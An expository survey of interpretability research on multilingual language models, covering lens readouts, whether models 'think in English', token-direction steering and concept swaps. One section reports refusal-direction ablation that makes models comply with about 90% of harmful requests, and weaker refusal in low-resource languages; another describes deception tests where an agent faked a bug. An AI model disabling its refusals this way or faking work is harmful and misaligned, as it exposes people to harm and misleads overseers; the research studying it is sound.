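Byte-level models fragment words the most. Their vocabulary consists of the 256 possible bytes and a few special tokens, so almost every word in every language takes several tokens. They also need more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* cites figures of 3.5 times as many bytes as English for Burmese and 3.9 times for Shan, another language of Myanmar.

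In a byte-level model, a logit-lens readout is a prediction of the next byte. If the model is about to write "black hole", the correct readout is "b", which also fits "bread" and "bomb". The top entry can distinguish at most 256 possibilities, or 8 bits of information, compared with about 17.6 bits for GPT-5's vocabulary.

The J-lens also measures effects on later positions, so it might rank the letters b, l, a, c and k highly together. But it would not give their order, so an analyst would have to work out which letters belonged to the word and how to arrange them. No published study appears to have tried this.

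A byte vocabulary also limits how much of an activation can affect the readout. If a model has 2,048 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 259 tokens, its unembedding matrix W_U has only 259 rows, which span at most 259 of the 2,048 dimensions. Changes in the remaining 1,789 dimensions (87%) can affect the scores only through the overall rescaling by "norm". The J-lens has the same limit at each layer, because multiplying W_U by J_ℓ does not add rows. In a model with an ordinary vocabulary, the token directions typically span the whole space.

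The model can still use those other dimensions to represent whole words. Yang and colleagues could look for whole words in models reading single characters only because those models had already learned vectors for word tokens. A byte-level model has no such vectors, so to find whole words in it, researchers would need a method that works without them, such as a probe, the Template Lens or Patchscopes.

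Another option is to change what the bytes stand for. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes MYTE, which assigns unused byte codes to meaningful parts of words. This reduces the differences in encoded text length between languages, but it requires a dictionary of word parts. In Turkish, a lens on such a model might return a recognisable stem or ending, where an ordinary byte model would give a single letter.

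## What the language of a readout shows

When a model works in French or Chinese, a lens applied to its middle layers often returns English words. Some researchers have concluded that multilingual models "think in English". If that were true, an analyst who reads only English could follow a model's reasoning in any language.

The argument runs as follows:

1. While a model processes or writes another language, its middle-layer readouts contain English words for the concepts involved.
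2. If a readout is in English, the representation behind it is in English too.
3. The model uses that representation to arrive at its answer.

Researchers have found English words in the readouts of many models, and some experiments show that models use the directions that decode to those words. Inferring the language of the representation from the language of the readout is less well supported, because a lens can return only tokens from its vocabulary.

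### The evidence for English

The debate began with Wendler and colleagues' *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), which applied the logit lens to models trained mainly on English. In tasks with single-token answers, English words appeared in the middle layers and words in the target language appeared later. Wendler and colleagues argued that the models represent concepts in a language-neutral form that is closer to English than to other languages, which is a more cautious claim than that the models work in English.

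In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defended a stronger claim. They had four models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and looked for English equivalents of each word in the logit-lens readouts. As Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens returned the English words for "eau", "lac" and "soleil" (water, lake and sun), but not for grammatical words such as "du" and "le". In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared in the readouts several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("grow").

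The language of the readouts also depends on the training data. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compared three models translating single words. In Llama 3.1 8B, trained mostly on English, English dominated until the last layers. In a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers even when the source word was English. Aya 23 8B, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed several languages at once when translating from English to Chinese, including Japanese, though English was still the strongest.

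### How the studies matched words

All three studies had to decide when a word counts as appearing in a readout, and their choices affect which languages can appear. Wendler and colleagues' tasks use single-token answers, which are simple to match but exclude most words in languages whose words the tokenizer splits heavily.

Schut and colleagues included longer words. They kept the decoded tokens that appear in an English dictionary and asked GPT-4o to pick the one closest in meaning to the word the model wrote. A match could be a translation, a close synonym or part of an English phrase, such as "turned" for the Dutch "bleek" ("turned out"). They did not run the same search for French or Chinese words, so their figures measure how often an English equivalent appeared without comparing English to the other languages.

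The study's data also show how much the vocabularies favour English. The first five columns below give the share of test words that have their own token. The last column gives the share of Mandarin words for which the lens returned an English equivalent.

| Model | English | Mandarin | German | Dutch | French | Mandarin words matched in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 78% | 52% | 53% | 61% | 71% |
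| Mixtral 8x22B | 87% | 0% | 23% | 27% | 33% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 55% | 27% | 30% | 31% | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 79% | 73% | 31% | 45% | 50% | 41% |

In Mixtral, 87% of the English test words have their own token but none of the Mandarin ones do, so the lens could not have returned any Mandarin test word whole. Vocabulary can't fully explain the English readouts, though, because Gemma has tokens for more of the Mandarin words than any other model here and still had the highest rate of English matches. Gemma's training is a more likely cause, since Schut and colleagues list English as its only main language.

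Words spelled the same in two languages are another problem. "Water" is both Dutch and English, so the token could belong to either language. Schut and colleagues marked such cases separately in their results. Their word list has 14 words shared between English and Dutch but none between English and German, presumably because German capitalises "Bus", "Film" and "Hand". If the main analysis also treated capitalised words as different, some of its German matches could simply be German.

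The Aya-23 study used test words chosen to share few tokens across languages, and it summed over synonyms. Both choices treat languages more evenly, but the researchers do not explain how they scored words with several tokens. Japanese and Chinese still shared some tokens, so part of the "Japanese" in Aya's readouts may have been Chinese. The main example was a translation from English, so some of its English readouts may have come from the prompt.

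### The nearest token

A rival explanation is that the middle layers represent concepts in a language-neutral way and the lens returns whichever token lies nearest. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, standing for a certain city, for English and for Chinese, and the unembedding matrix contained these two rows (all numbers are invented):

London = (3, 1, 0), 伦敦 = (3, 0, 1)

An activation of (2, 0.1, 0) gives "London" a score of 6.1 and 伦敦, the Chinese name for London, a score of 6.0. The lens ranks "London" first, although 6.0 of its 6.1 comes from the part both tokens share. A slight bias toward English, the main training language, would be enough to fill a list of top tokens with English words.

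On this view, a model trained on a lot of Chinese should return Chinese tokens even for English input. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen3-Omni, which accepts sound as well as text. They applied the logit lens at the positions where the model receives audio, using 948 clips with English prompts. Among top-ranked tokens that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% Chinese, and no other language exceeded 4.3%. On a music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian.

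These figures would be weak evidence about concepts if common Chinese tokens simply ranked high everywhere. Fan and colleagues therefore checked whether the Chinese words fit the clips. The Chinese word for music ranked first at least once on 30% of the music clips, compared with 6% of the 610 others. Chinese words for birds were 9 to 20 times as common on recordings of birdsong as elsewhere. The Chinese tokens therefore carry information about the sound.

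This is hard to reconcile with a model that thinks only in English. By the argument that opened this section, Qwen3-Omni would be thinking in Chinese more than a third of the time while it processed English clips. The control does not prove that the concept is language-neutral, because the model could have separate English and Chinese representations of music. The percentages also depend on the vocabulary, because counting only real words favours languages whose words often have their own token, such as Chinese, where a single character is often a word. A German word split into three tokens would rarely count.

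Sometimes only one language has a token for a concept. For example, the Chinese token for "what does it mean" appears in J-lens readouts of another Qwen model. This may show only that the vocabulary has a Chinese token for the model's state but no English one.

### Splitting a token's score into shared parts

In the London example, the shared part of the score was visible because each row had only three numbers, but rows in real unembedding matrices have thousands. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SRP, that finds shared parts in these larger matrices.

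SRP trains an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations. It rewrites the row w of each token as

w = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

Here μ is the average row, the directions d are features that all tokens can share, and r is the part of the row that the features don't reproduce. Each token has its own strengths z, most of which are zero. For Qwen3.5 2B, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and each row uses at most 256 of them. Training rewards reconstructing the rows accurately and producing accurate scores for the tokens that the model ranks first.

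A token's score is the dot product of its row with h̃, the activation after the lens has transformed it (for the J-lens, norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). Because the row is now a sum, the score is a sum too:

score = h̃ · μ + z₁(h̃ · d₁) + z₂(h̃ · d₂) + … + h̃ · r

Each term z(h̃ · d) is one feature's contribution to the score. It is large if the token uses the feature strongly and the activation points along it. A negative contribution lowers the score. The μ term is the same for every token, so it cancels out when a researcher compares two tokens. SRP only shows what the lens's scores consist of, without changing the lens or the scores.

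He et al. gave Qwen3.5 2B the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 points higher than "insect". Of that difference, the features together contributed 20.43 points and the leftover part contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from features related to software defects.

The token "bug" has one row for all its senses, including insects and software errors, so a readout that ranks "bug" first does not distinguish between them. The feature contributions do distinguish between them. Insect-related features contributed more to the token's score in a context about insects, and software-related features contributed more in a context about software.

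To test this on more words, the researchers used a public collection of sentences labelled with the intended sense of an ambiguous word. For each sense, they chose the eight features whose contributions differed most from those in the other senses. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features contributed most.

| Method | Qwen3.5 2B (20 words) | Qwen3.5 9B (20 words) | R1-distilled Llama 8B (13 words) |
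|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Same, with shuffled sense labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All feature contributions | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Whole activation | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

Most of the information about the intended sense is thus present in the token's score, and a ranked list of tokens hides it.

SRP also has limits. Across six models, its features reproduced the difference between two tokens' scores with the right sign and an error below 50% in 72% to 81% of cases. This was 9 to 17 percentage points better than the best simpler method, but many comparisons remain poorly explained. The explanations are also long. In Qwen3.5 2B, it typically took 76 features to account for 80% of the total contributions. A second dictionary trained on the same rows can divide a score differently, so individual features may not correspond to fixed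 units of meaning. Because SRP analyses the scores of existing tokens, it does not add an entry for "black hole".

### The same activation read in two languages

Researchers must fit the J-lens and the tuned lens on a collection of text, which the logit lens does not require. He et al. found that the language of this text can determine the language of the readout, an effect they call corpus conditionality.

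In one experiment, Qwen3.5 9B was told in a Chinese prompt that the capital of China is Beijing and asked for the capital of the UK. At layer 26, a J-lens fitted on English text returned "London", while one fitted on Chinese text returned 伦敦 ("London") from the same activation.

The likely cause is that the J-lens averages over texts. Strengthening the concept of London makes the model more likely to write "London" in English texts and 伦敦 in Chinese texts. In the invented example above, a lens fitted on Chinese texts would only have to raise the third number of the activation from 0 to 0.2 for 伦敦 to score higher, 6.2 to 6.1.

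He and colleagues measured the effect on 80 prompts. For Ministral 3 8B, they fitted two lenses on separate sets of 100 English texts and two on separate sets of 100 Chinese texts. Comparing the two lenses for the same language shows how much a readout changes when only the choice of texts differs. They also used SRP to find each lens's dominant feature, the one that contributed most to the score of that lens's top token.

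| Layer of Ministral 3 8B | Different top token, same language | Different top token, English and Chinese | Same dominant feature, English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8–10% | 100% | 44–45% |
| 26 | 1–6% | 85% | 76–78% |
| 28 | 1–2% | 66–70% | 76% |
| 31 | 4–5% | 64–65% | 66–69% |

At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses fitted on the same language differed on at most 10%. The effect also occurs between languages that share a script. In Qwen3.5 9B, English and German lenses differed on up to 87% of prompts, even after the researchers excluded words that look alike in the two languages. Using 300 texts for each lens instead of 100 made little difference to the rates.

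Switching lenses can reverse a conclusion about which language a model thinks in. On 39 of the 80 prompts, the English lens for Qwen returned mostly Latin script across the layers, while the Chinese lens returned mostly Chinese characters. The activations were the same in every comparison, but an analyst using the English lens could conclude that the model was thinking in English, and one using the Chinese lens that it was thinking in Chinese. The split in scripts was less common with 300 texts per lens.

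Many of these disagreements concern only the choice of word. When the English and Chinese lenses returned different top tokens, they still shared a dominant feature in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. He and colleagues also compared all the feature contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity between the English and Chinese lenses averaged about 0.70 on both models, compared with less than 0.10 between readouts for different concepts in the same kind of task, so the overlap seems to reflect the meaning of the words. But lenses fitted on the same language reached 0.98 to 0.99, so the fitting text affects more than the final choice between two translations.

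The logit lens isn't fitted on any text, so the choice of fitting text cannot explain the English words that Wendler, Schut and their colleagues found with it. Those results depend on the model's training and vocabulary. The choice of fitting text does weaken the J-lens evidence, because fitting that lens mostly on English makes English readouts more likely.

### What happens when researchers change the activations

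*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the strongest J-lens evidence for thinking in English. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), and the middle layers showed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for these two English tokens with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long").

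The swap shows that the model uses something along those directions, but not that it is specific to English. If "big" and 大 share features, as "London" and 伦敦 do, swapping the direction for "big" also changes those shared features. If repeating the experiment in the same layers with the directions for 大 and 长 worked equally well, the shared features would be the likely cause.

Schut and colleagues steered models toward a topic while the models wrote in various languages. Steering vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the language the model was writing. They argue that if representations were fully language-neutral, all the vectors should work about equally well. This is good evidence of some English bias. But a model that processes English better may yield a cleaner vector from English sentences, even for a concept it represents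 in a language-neutral way. The vectors for the same topic in different languages were quite similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

Another of their experiments suggests that meaning and language are partly separate. They mixed the activations for "the capital of Canada" with those for the same phrase in another language. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, and the main change was in the language of the answer. The models tended to answer in English, another sign of bias.

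*Language Defaults Before Content* examined which layers of a model settle the language of its output and which settle the content. The researchers found sentences that a model translates well between one pair of languages, such as Hindi to English, but badly between another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last prompt token from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. They also tried activations from unrelated sentences and an average over many sentences. If these worked as well as the activation from the same sentence, the effect could not come from the sentence's content.

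In Gemma 3 4B, copying an activation from a translation into English had little effect before layer 15. By layer 16, it switched most outputs to English, and an activation from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the matching sentence. At layer 17, the matching activation also began to transfer content. On a reading test with four answer options, accuracy with the matching activation was 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while an activation from another question left accuracy near chance, at 26%. Switches to a specific language other than English mostly began at layers 22 to 24, but switches between close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk rarely worked at any layer.

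The order was the same in all three models.

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The researchers interpret the early switch as an English default that comes before content. However, the activations that caused it came from runs in which the prompt asked for English, so they may have carried an instruction to write English rather than a default that applies to every task. The experiment also changed only the last token, and other positions may carry content or language earlier. Its clearest result is that the output language can change without any information about the particular sentence. This fits a model that separates language from meaning better than one that stores meaning as English words.

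Even the name of a language in a readout does not show what controls the output language. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Spanish passages that did not mention the language, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts. They then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
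| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

(In the last task, the passage contained a French sentence.)

The same pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readouts for every kind of task, but the model used the "Spanish" direction only when it had to name the language or reason about it. It continued the text using other information about Spanish, which the swap did not change. An analyst could not have told from the readout which tasks depended on the "Spanish" direction.

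### What an English readout can establish

If a lens returns an English word, that token matched the activation better than any other token in the vocabulary, given how the researchers built the lens. This can be good evidence that the model represents the concept, but it is poor evidence that the representation is in English, because the vocabulary, the training data and the text used to fit the lens can each affect which language the word is in. The absence of Chinese words is equally weak evidence that the model isn't using Chinese.

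Comparisons are more informative when the model and the lens stay the same. For example, Schut and colleagues found a difference between nouns and grammatical words. Differences in fitting text or training data cannot explain this result, though the vocabulary may still contribute.

To show that a model reasons in English, researchers would have to change the specifically English part of an activation without changing the meaning shared across languages. SRP suggests one way to try this. Researchers could remove the features that English tokens share only with one another, keep those that "London" shares with 伦敦, and see whether the model's answers in Chinese get worse.

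## Steering with directions taken from the vocabulary

Each token in a lens readout has its own direction in the activations. A researcher who sees "London" in the readout can use these directions to try to strengthen London, remove it or replace it with Paris. This kind of steering works only for concepts that have a token.

The simplest form of steering with vocabulary directions changes only the final scores of chosen tokens, so it isn't steering in the strict sense. Other forms add a token's direction to the activations, remove it, or swap it for another token's. The main alternative needs no token and computes a direction from two sets of example texts, such as requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers.

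### Banning and boosting tokens

Raising a token's final score makes the model more likely to write it, and lowering the score by a large amount, such as 100, effectively bans it. Bans work badly on words that span several tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush et al., 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which is split into the tokens "cat" and "atonic". To stop the model from starting this word, a user has to ban "cat", which also blocks every other word that begins with that token.

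They tested bans in Gemma 3 12B, using lists of up to 8,000 words and phrases that the model overuses. With the longest list, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Their own method waits until the model has written a whole listed phrase, then returns to where the phrase began, makes the phrase's first token less likely at that point, and resumes generation. It removed all the listed phrases without lowering quality, but it slowed generation by 69% to 96%.

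Inflected languages also pose a problem, because banning one form of a word leaves its other forms available. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B play Taboo in Italian. Players describe a word without using certain related words or anything with the same stem.

| Method | Descriptions that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% |
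| Ban on tokens that match a forbidden stem | 98.5% |
| Going back after a forbidden word | 96.4% |
| Steering with SAE features | 55.7% |

The ban covers every token that starts with a forbidden stem or forms the start of one. A ban on *gatto* ("cat") would therefore cover a token such as "ga", which the model may need for unrelated words. Going back after the model has written a whole word avoids this problem.

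Both methods act on spelling, so the model can still express the idea in other words, as Taboo requires. SAE steering targeted the concepts themselves. The researchers found the feature most active on each forbidden word, averaged these features' directions and pushed the activations away from the average. The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, so SAE steering's 55.7% should be compared with the 34.0% without restrictions.

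Gemma also had to guess the target words from the descriptions. The target's first token was among Gemma's top ten guesses for 21.1% of the SAE descriptions, 17.0% of those produced by going back, and 11.3% of those produced with the prompt instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that SAE steering preserves the associations needed for a good clue. A simpler explanation is that many of the SAE descriptions still contained forbidden words, which are the best clues.

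Changing token scores works better when an unwanted behaviour has typical tokens. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes score changes trained to make a model's answers more accurate. These changes lowered the scores of 5,602 tokens, including "Reply" and "edited", because the model tended to finish a solution and then continue with the rest of a web page. Such tokens aren't wrong in themselves, according to the paper.

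### Adding a token's direction

To strengthen a token's concept inside the model, a researcher adds a multiple of its J-lens direction to the activation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that when the added vector is very small, no other vector of the same length raises the token's score more, averaged over contexts. This isn't guaranteed for larger vectors. The result also applies only to a single token, so for "black hole" it gives the best direction for promoting "black", whatever word comes next.

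*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of this kind of steering. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. Claude named the added concept in most trials. For example, when they added the direction for "lightning" during the user's message, Claude reported lightning. The word hadn't appeared earlier in its answer, so the direction made the concept available without forcing the model to write it immediately.

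### How a swap works

A swap exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Suppose an activation has three numbers, (9, 6, 5), and two tokens have these directions (all numbers are invented):

France = (2, 1, 0), China = (1, 2, 0)

1. Read how much of each direction the activation contains. Here (9, 6, 5) = 4 · France + 1 · China + (0, 0, 5), so the coordinates are 4 and 1.
2. Exchange the coordinates, so that France gets 1 and China gets 4.
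3. Write them back. The new activation is 1 · France + 4 · China + (0, 0, 5) = (6, 9, 5).

For real activations, the formula is

h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

The columns of V are the two directions, and its pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the best-fitting coordinates c even when the directions overlap. σ swaps the two coordinates, and α is the strength, normally 1. Doubling α goes past an exact swap, and in the example it gives (3, 12, 5), with coordinates of −2 for France and 7 for China.

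The size of the change depends on the gap between the two coordinates. If they had been 1.2 and 1, the swap would have changed almost nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and replaced the unspoken concept "spider" with "ant" at every token position, which changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the concept produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

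The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers. The concept swap took effect earlier in the model, by about 17% of its depth, so the model was probably using "spider" before it had computed "8".

### Countries, months, animals and numbers

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to prompts about different properties of one concept, such as the capital, language and continent of France. The test covered four categories of concept, with 48 trials for each.

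At normal steering strength, the right answer for the new concept came first in 42 of 48 trials for countries and 0 of 48 for number relations. Steering succeeded in some trials for months and few for animals, with 34 successes in 96 trials combined. Doubling the strength raised the total for all four categories from 76 to 101 of 192.

All the number words had J-lens directions, so a missing token cannot explain the failures. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps worked best when the original concept's direction closely matched the activation before any intervention. The match was closest for countries and weakest for number words. They suggest that the model's working representation of a small number may not align with the direction for its token. Alternatively, the model may do this arithmetic outside the J-space.

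Another possibility is that the intervention was too weak. In most failures, the original answer remained the top-ranked one, and the intended answer often appeared further down the list. Doubling the strength produced 25 more successes, but 91 trials still failed. The two explanations also overlap, because a token direction that matches the activation poorly may have a small coordinate, which leaves little to swap. More strength would help only if later layers use that direction.

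Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a public tool for trying J-lens swaps on open models, comes with a warning that smaller models are easy to steer too strongly and that swaps on them work better in fewer layers. If a swap fails at one strength, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

### Removing words about ethics

Removing many token directions at once tests how much of a behaviour a word list captures. Gurnee and colleagues first trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its conduct. They cut task transcripts off partway through, added a question to prompt reflection, and trained the model only on answers based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They never asked it to reflect in the later tests.

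In one test, the model had to report progress on a task in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. In the other, it played professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Scores ranged from 0 for full honesty to 1 for full deception.

The researchers then compared J-lens readouts before and after the training. They took the tokens that had risen most and kept those about ethics, reflection and thinking, such as "honestly" and "truth". They kept 176 tokens for the first test and 63 for the second, and removed those tokens' directions from the middle layers of both models.

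| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked bug (176 tokens) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions (63 tokens) | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the faked-bug test, the removal undid 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement. The same removal did not change the original model's score, so general damage to the model is an unlikely cause.

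On the other test, the removal undid 0.18 of the 0.33 improvement, but it also made the original model worse by 0.10, so some of the 0.18 may have nothing to do with the training. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. The 63 tokens account for between a quarter and just over half of the improvement, depending on which comparison is fairer. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the rest to concepts outside their list or to changes that the lens does not capture.

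The setting was also unusually well suited to a word list. The model was trained on writing about ethics, which should favour representations close to words. The researchers could also see which tokens had risen, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to guess the list.

### Directions from examples

Gurnee and colleagues compared token directions with vectors computed from examples. In one test, Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and named it. To compute each item's vector from examples, they took the activation just before Claude's response to "Tell me about" that item and subtracted the average for 100 others. For two-step questions, they averaged activations over several prompts that implied the same concept. They then swapped each vector's J-space component, the part built from token directions, separately from the rest of the vector.

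| What the researchers swapped | New item in top five | New answer to two-step question first |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the example-based vector built from token directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the example-based vector | 5% | 28% |

Token directions did better than directions derived from examples at naming an item, and about equally well on two-step questions. But the concepts tested all had tokens, so the comparison could not show the main advantage of examples, which is that they can also represent concepts without tokens.

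Refusing a harmful request is harder to reduce to one token. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed a refusal direction in several languages as

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

They used 128 requests of each kind. They still relied on the vocabulary to choose among candidate directions, because they checked the probability of tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" in English. That check would probably work poorly in a script where most words begin with the same byte.

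They tested the directions on 572 harmful requests in English and in translations into 13 other languages. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 3.5% in German, 10.0% in Thai, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised compliance to about 90% or more in every language in which the model normally refuses. The same happened in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

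The researchers added the English direction to Gemma to increase refusals. Compliance fell to 0% in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where it fell only from 58% to 28%.

### Where transfer between languages weakens

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

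| Language of the request | No change | English direction removed | Belarusian removed | Bashkir removed | Tajik removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 100% | 93% | 6% | 33% | – |
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 96% | 44% | 72% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 90% | 72% | 89% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 92% | 43% |

The model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, which left little room for an increase. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room each removal used:

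Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The English direction scores 0.81 on Bashkir, where compliance rose by only 10 percentage points. The Bashkir direction scores −1.30 on Bashkir, because removing it made the model refuse more often.

Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian (a Δ of 0.63) and from 5% to 33% in English. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to change refusal reliably in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. Tajik examples evidently contain some of the shared refusal direction, even though removing the Tajik direction has no effect in Tajik itself.

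These directions need no token for refusal, so gaps in the vocabulary can't be the direct cause of the weak results. A likelier cause is that the model rarely refuses in Bashkir or Tajik, so the harmful and harmless examples differ little in whether they trigger refusal. Ivanova points to limited training data, but the experiment varied neither the training data nor the tokenizer. The choice of layer may also matter, because the Bashkir direction came from layer 30, where it was nearly perpendicular to the English one, and the two were most similar around layers 35 to 40. The study also covers only one model and relies on machine translation.

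Other work suggests that languages only partly share steering directions. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the best refusal directions for English and Chinese came from nearby layers and token positions. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which blends the activations of individual neurons, argues that transfer works best when the languages' activations stay distinct. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) averages the directions from other languages and removes that component from the target language's direction to separate the shared part from the rest.

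### Comparisons still missing

No published study appears to have compared token directions for words such as "sorry" or "refuse" with an example-based refusal direction across these languages. No one seems to have repeated the failed number swaps with complete example-based vectors either. Doing so could show whether the number tokens' directions caused the failure.

The closest test for concepts without a token used the Template Lens, which computes directions from example passages. These directions kept working in swaps as words got longer, but the comparison did not vary the language. It remains unknown how much better example-based steering would work than steering with the available tokens in Amharic or Odia, where a token may be only part of a character.

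## Whether dictionary features and their labels hold across languages

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions by reconstructing activations, without using the vocabulary, so a feature could represent "black hole", a Turkish verb in all its forms, or an idea that has no name in any language. But each activation an SAE learns from belongs to one token, and most of those tokens come from the languages that dominate the training text. Its features could therefore be tied to particular tokens, scripts or languages.

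Most users also know a feature only by its label. If a feature labelled "deception" responded mainly to deception in English, users could not tell this from the label.

### Features that track tokens

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35% to 45% of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. In layer 8, 76% of the features could be activated by a single token with no text before it.

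They give two reasons. An activation in GPT-2 is usually close to the one the model would compute from the last three tokens alone. Some short sequences are also more than a million times as common as others. Because SAE training minimises the average error, a feature that helps a little on a very common token can be worth more than one that helps a lot on a rare idea. Invented numbers show the size of the effect:

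| Possible feature | Error removed when active | Share of positions | Average error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "the" | 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 |
| Deception | 2 | 0.001% | 0.00002 |

The feature for "the" reduces the average error 250 times as much, so the SAE learns it first.

The SAEs also reconstructed rare tokens less accurately than common ones, and rarer tokens with related meanings tended to share a feature. Dooms and Wilhelm worked with English text. If these patterns also hold for a multilingual dictionary, languages that are rare in its training text would get fewer and coarser features.

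Tracking short sequences can sometimes be useful, because a feature that responds to several tokens can represent a word that no lens could return. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that many common words take more than one token, and features in later layers responded more often to pairs of tokens. A minority of the layer 8 features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

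To free features for such meanings, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE a table with one learned vector for each token t:

reconstruction = W_dec f + b + W_lookup(t)

The first two terms are the usual sum of features and the constant vector. The third supplies the part of the activation that usually accompanies the current token, so the features need to account only for the rest. In SAEs trained this way, fewer than 5% of features activated on any single token, and the SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. The tests covered only GPT-2 small and, briefly, Pythia 1.4B. The table would probably help less with heavily split words, because it uses only the last piece. For "northeastern", it would supply what usually accompanies "astern". Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending it to longer sequences.

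*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves part of the dictionary for features that should stay similar from one token to the next, and uses the rest for details of individual tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that this method still rewards surface detail along with meaning, because it trains the SAE to reproduce each token's activation. It proposes training on longer spans. A feature that stayed active across all the pieces of a word would suit languages whose words are split into many tokens, but neither paper appears to have tested this.

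### Features tied to one language

Some features respond to a language more than to any particular content. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds them by comparing averages:

ν = (average activation in language L) − (average activation across the other languages)

A feature that averages 6 on French text and 0.5 on other languages has a ν of 5.5 for French. The features with the highest ν for a language count as specific to it.

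*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* instead uses how often a feature is active. The researchers measured this in 15 languages, rescaled the rates so that they added up to 1, and computed the entropy of the resulting shares p:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

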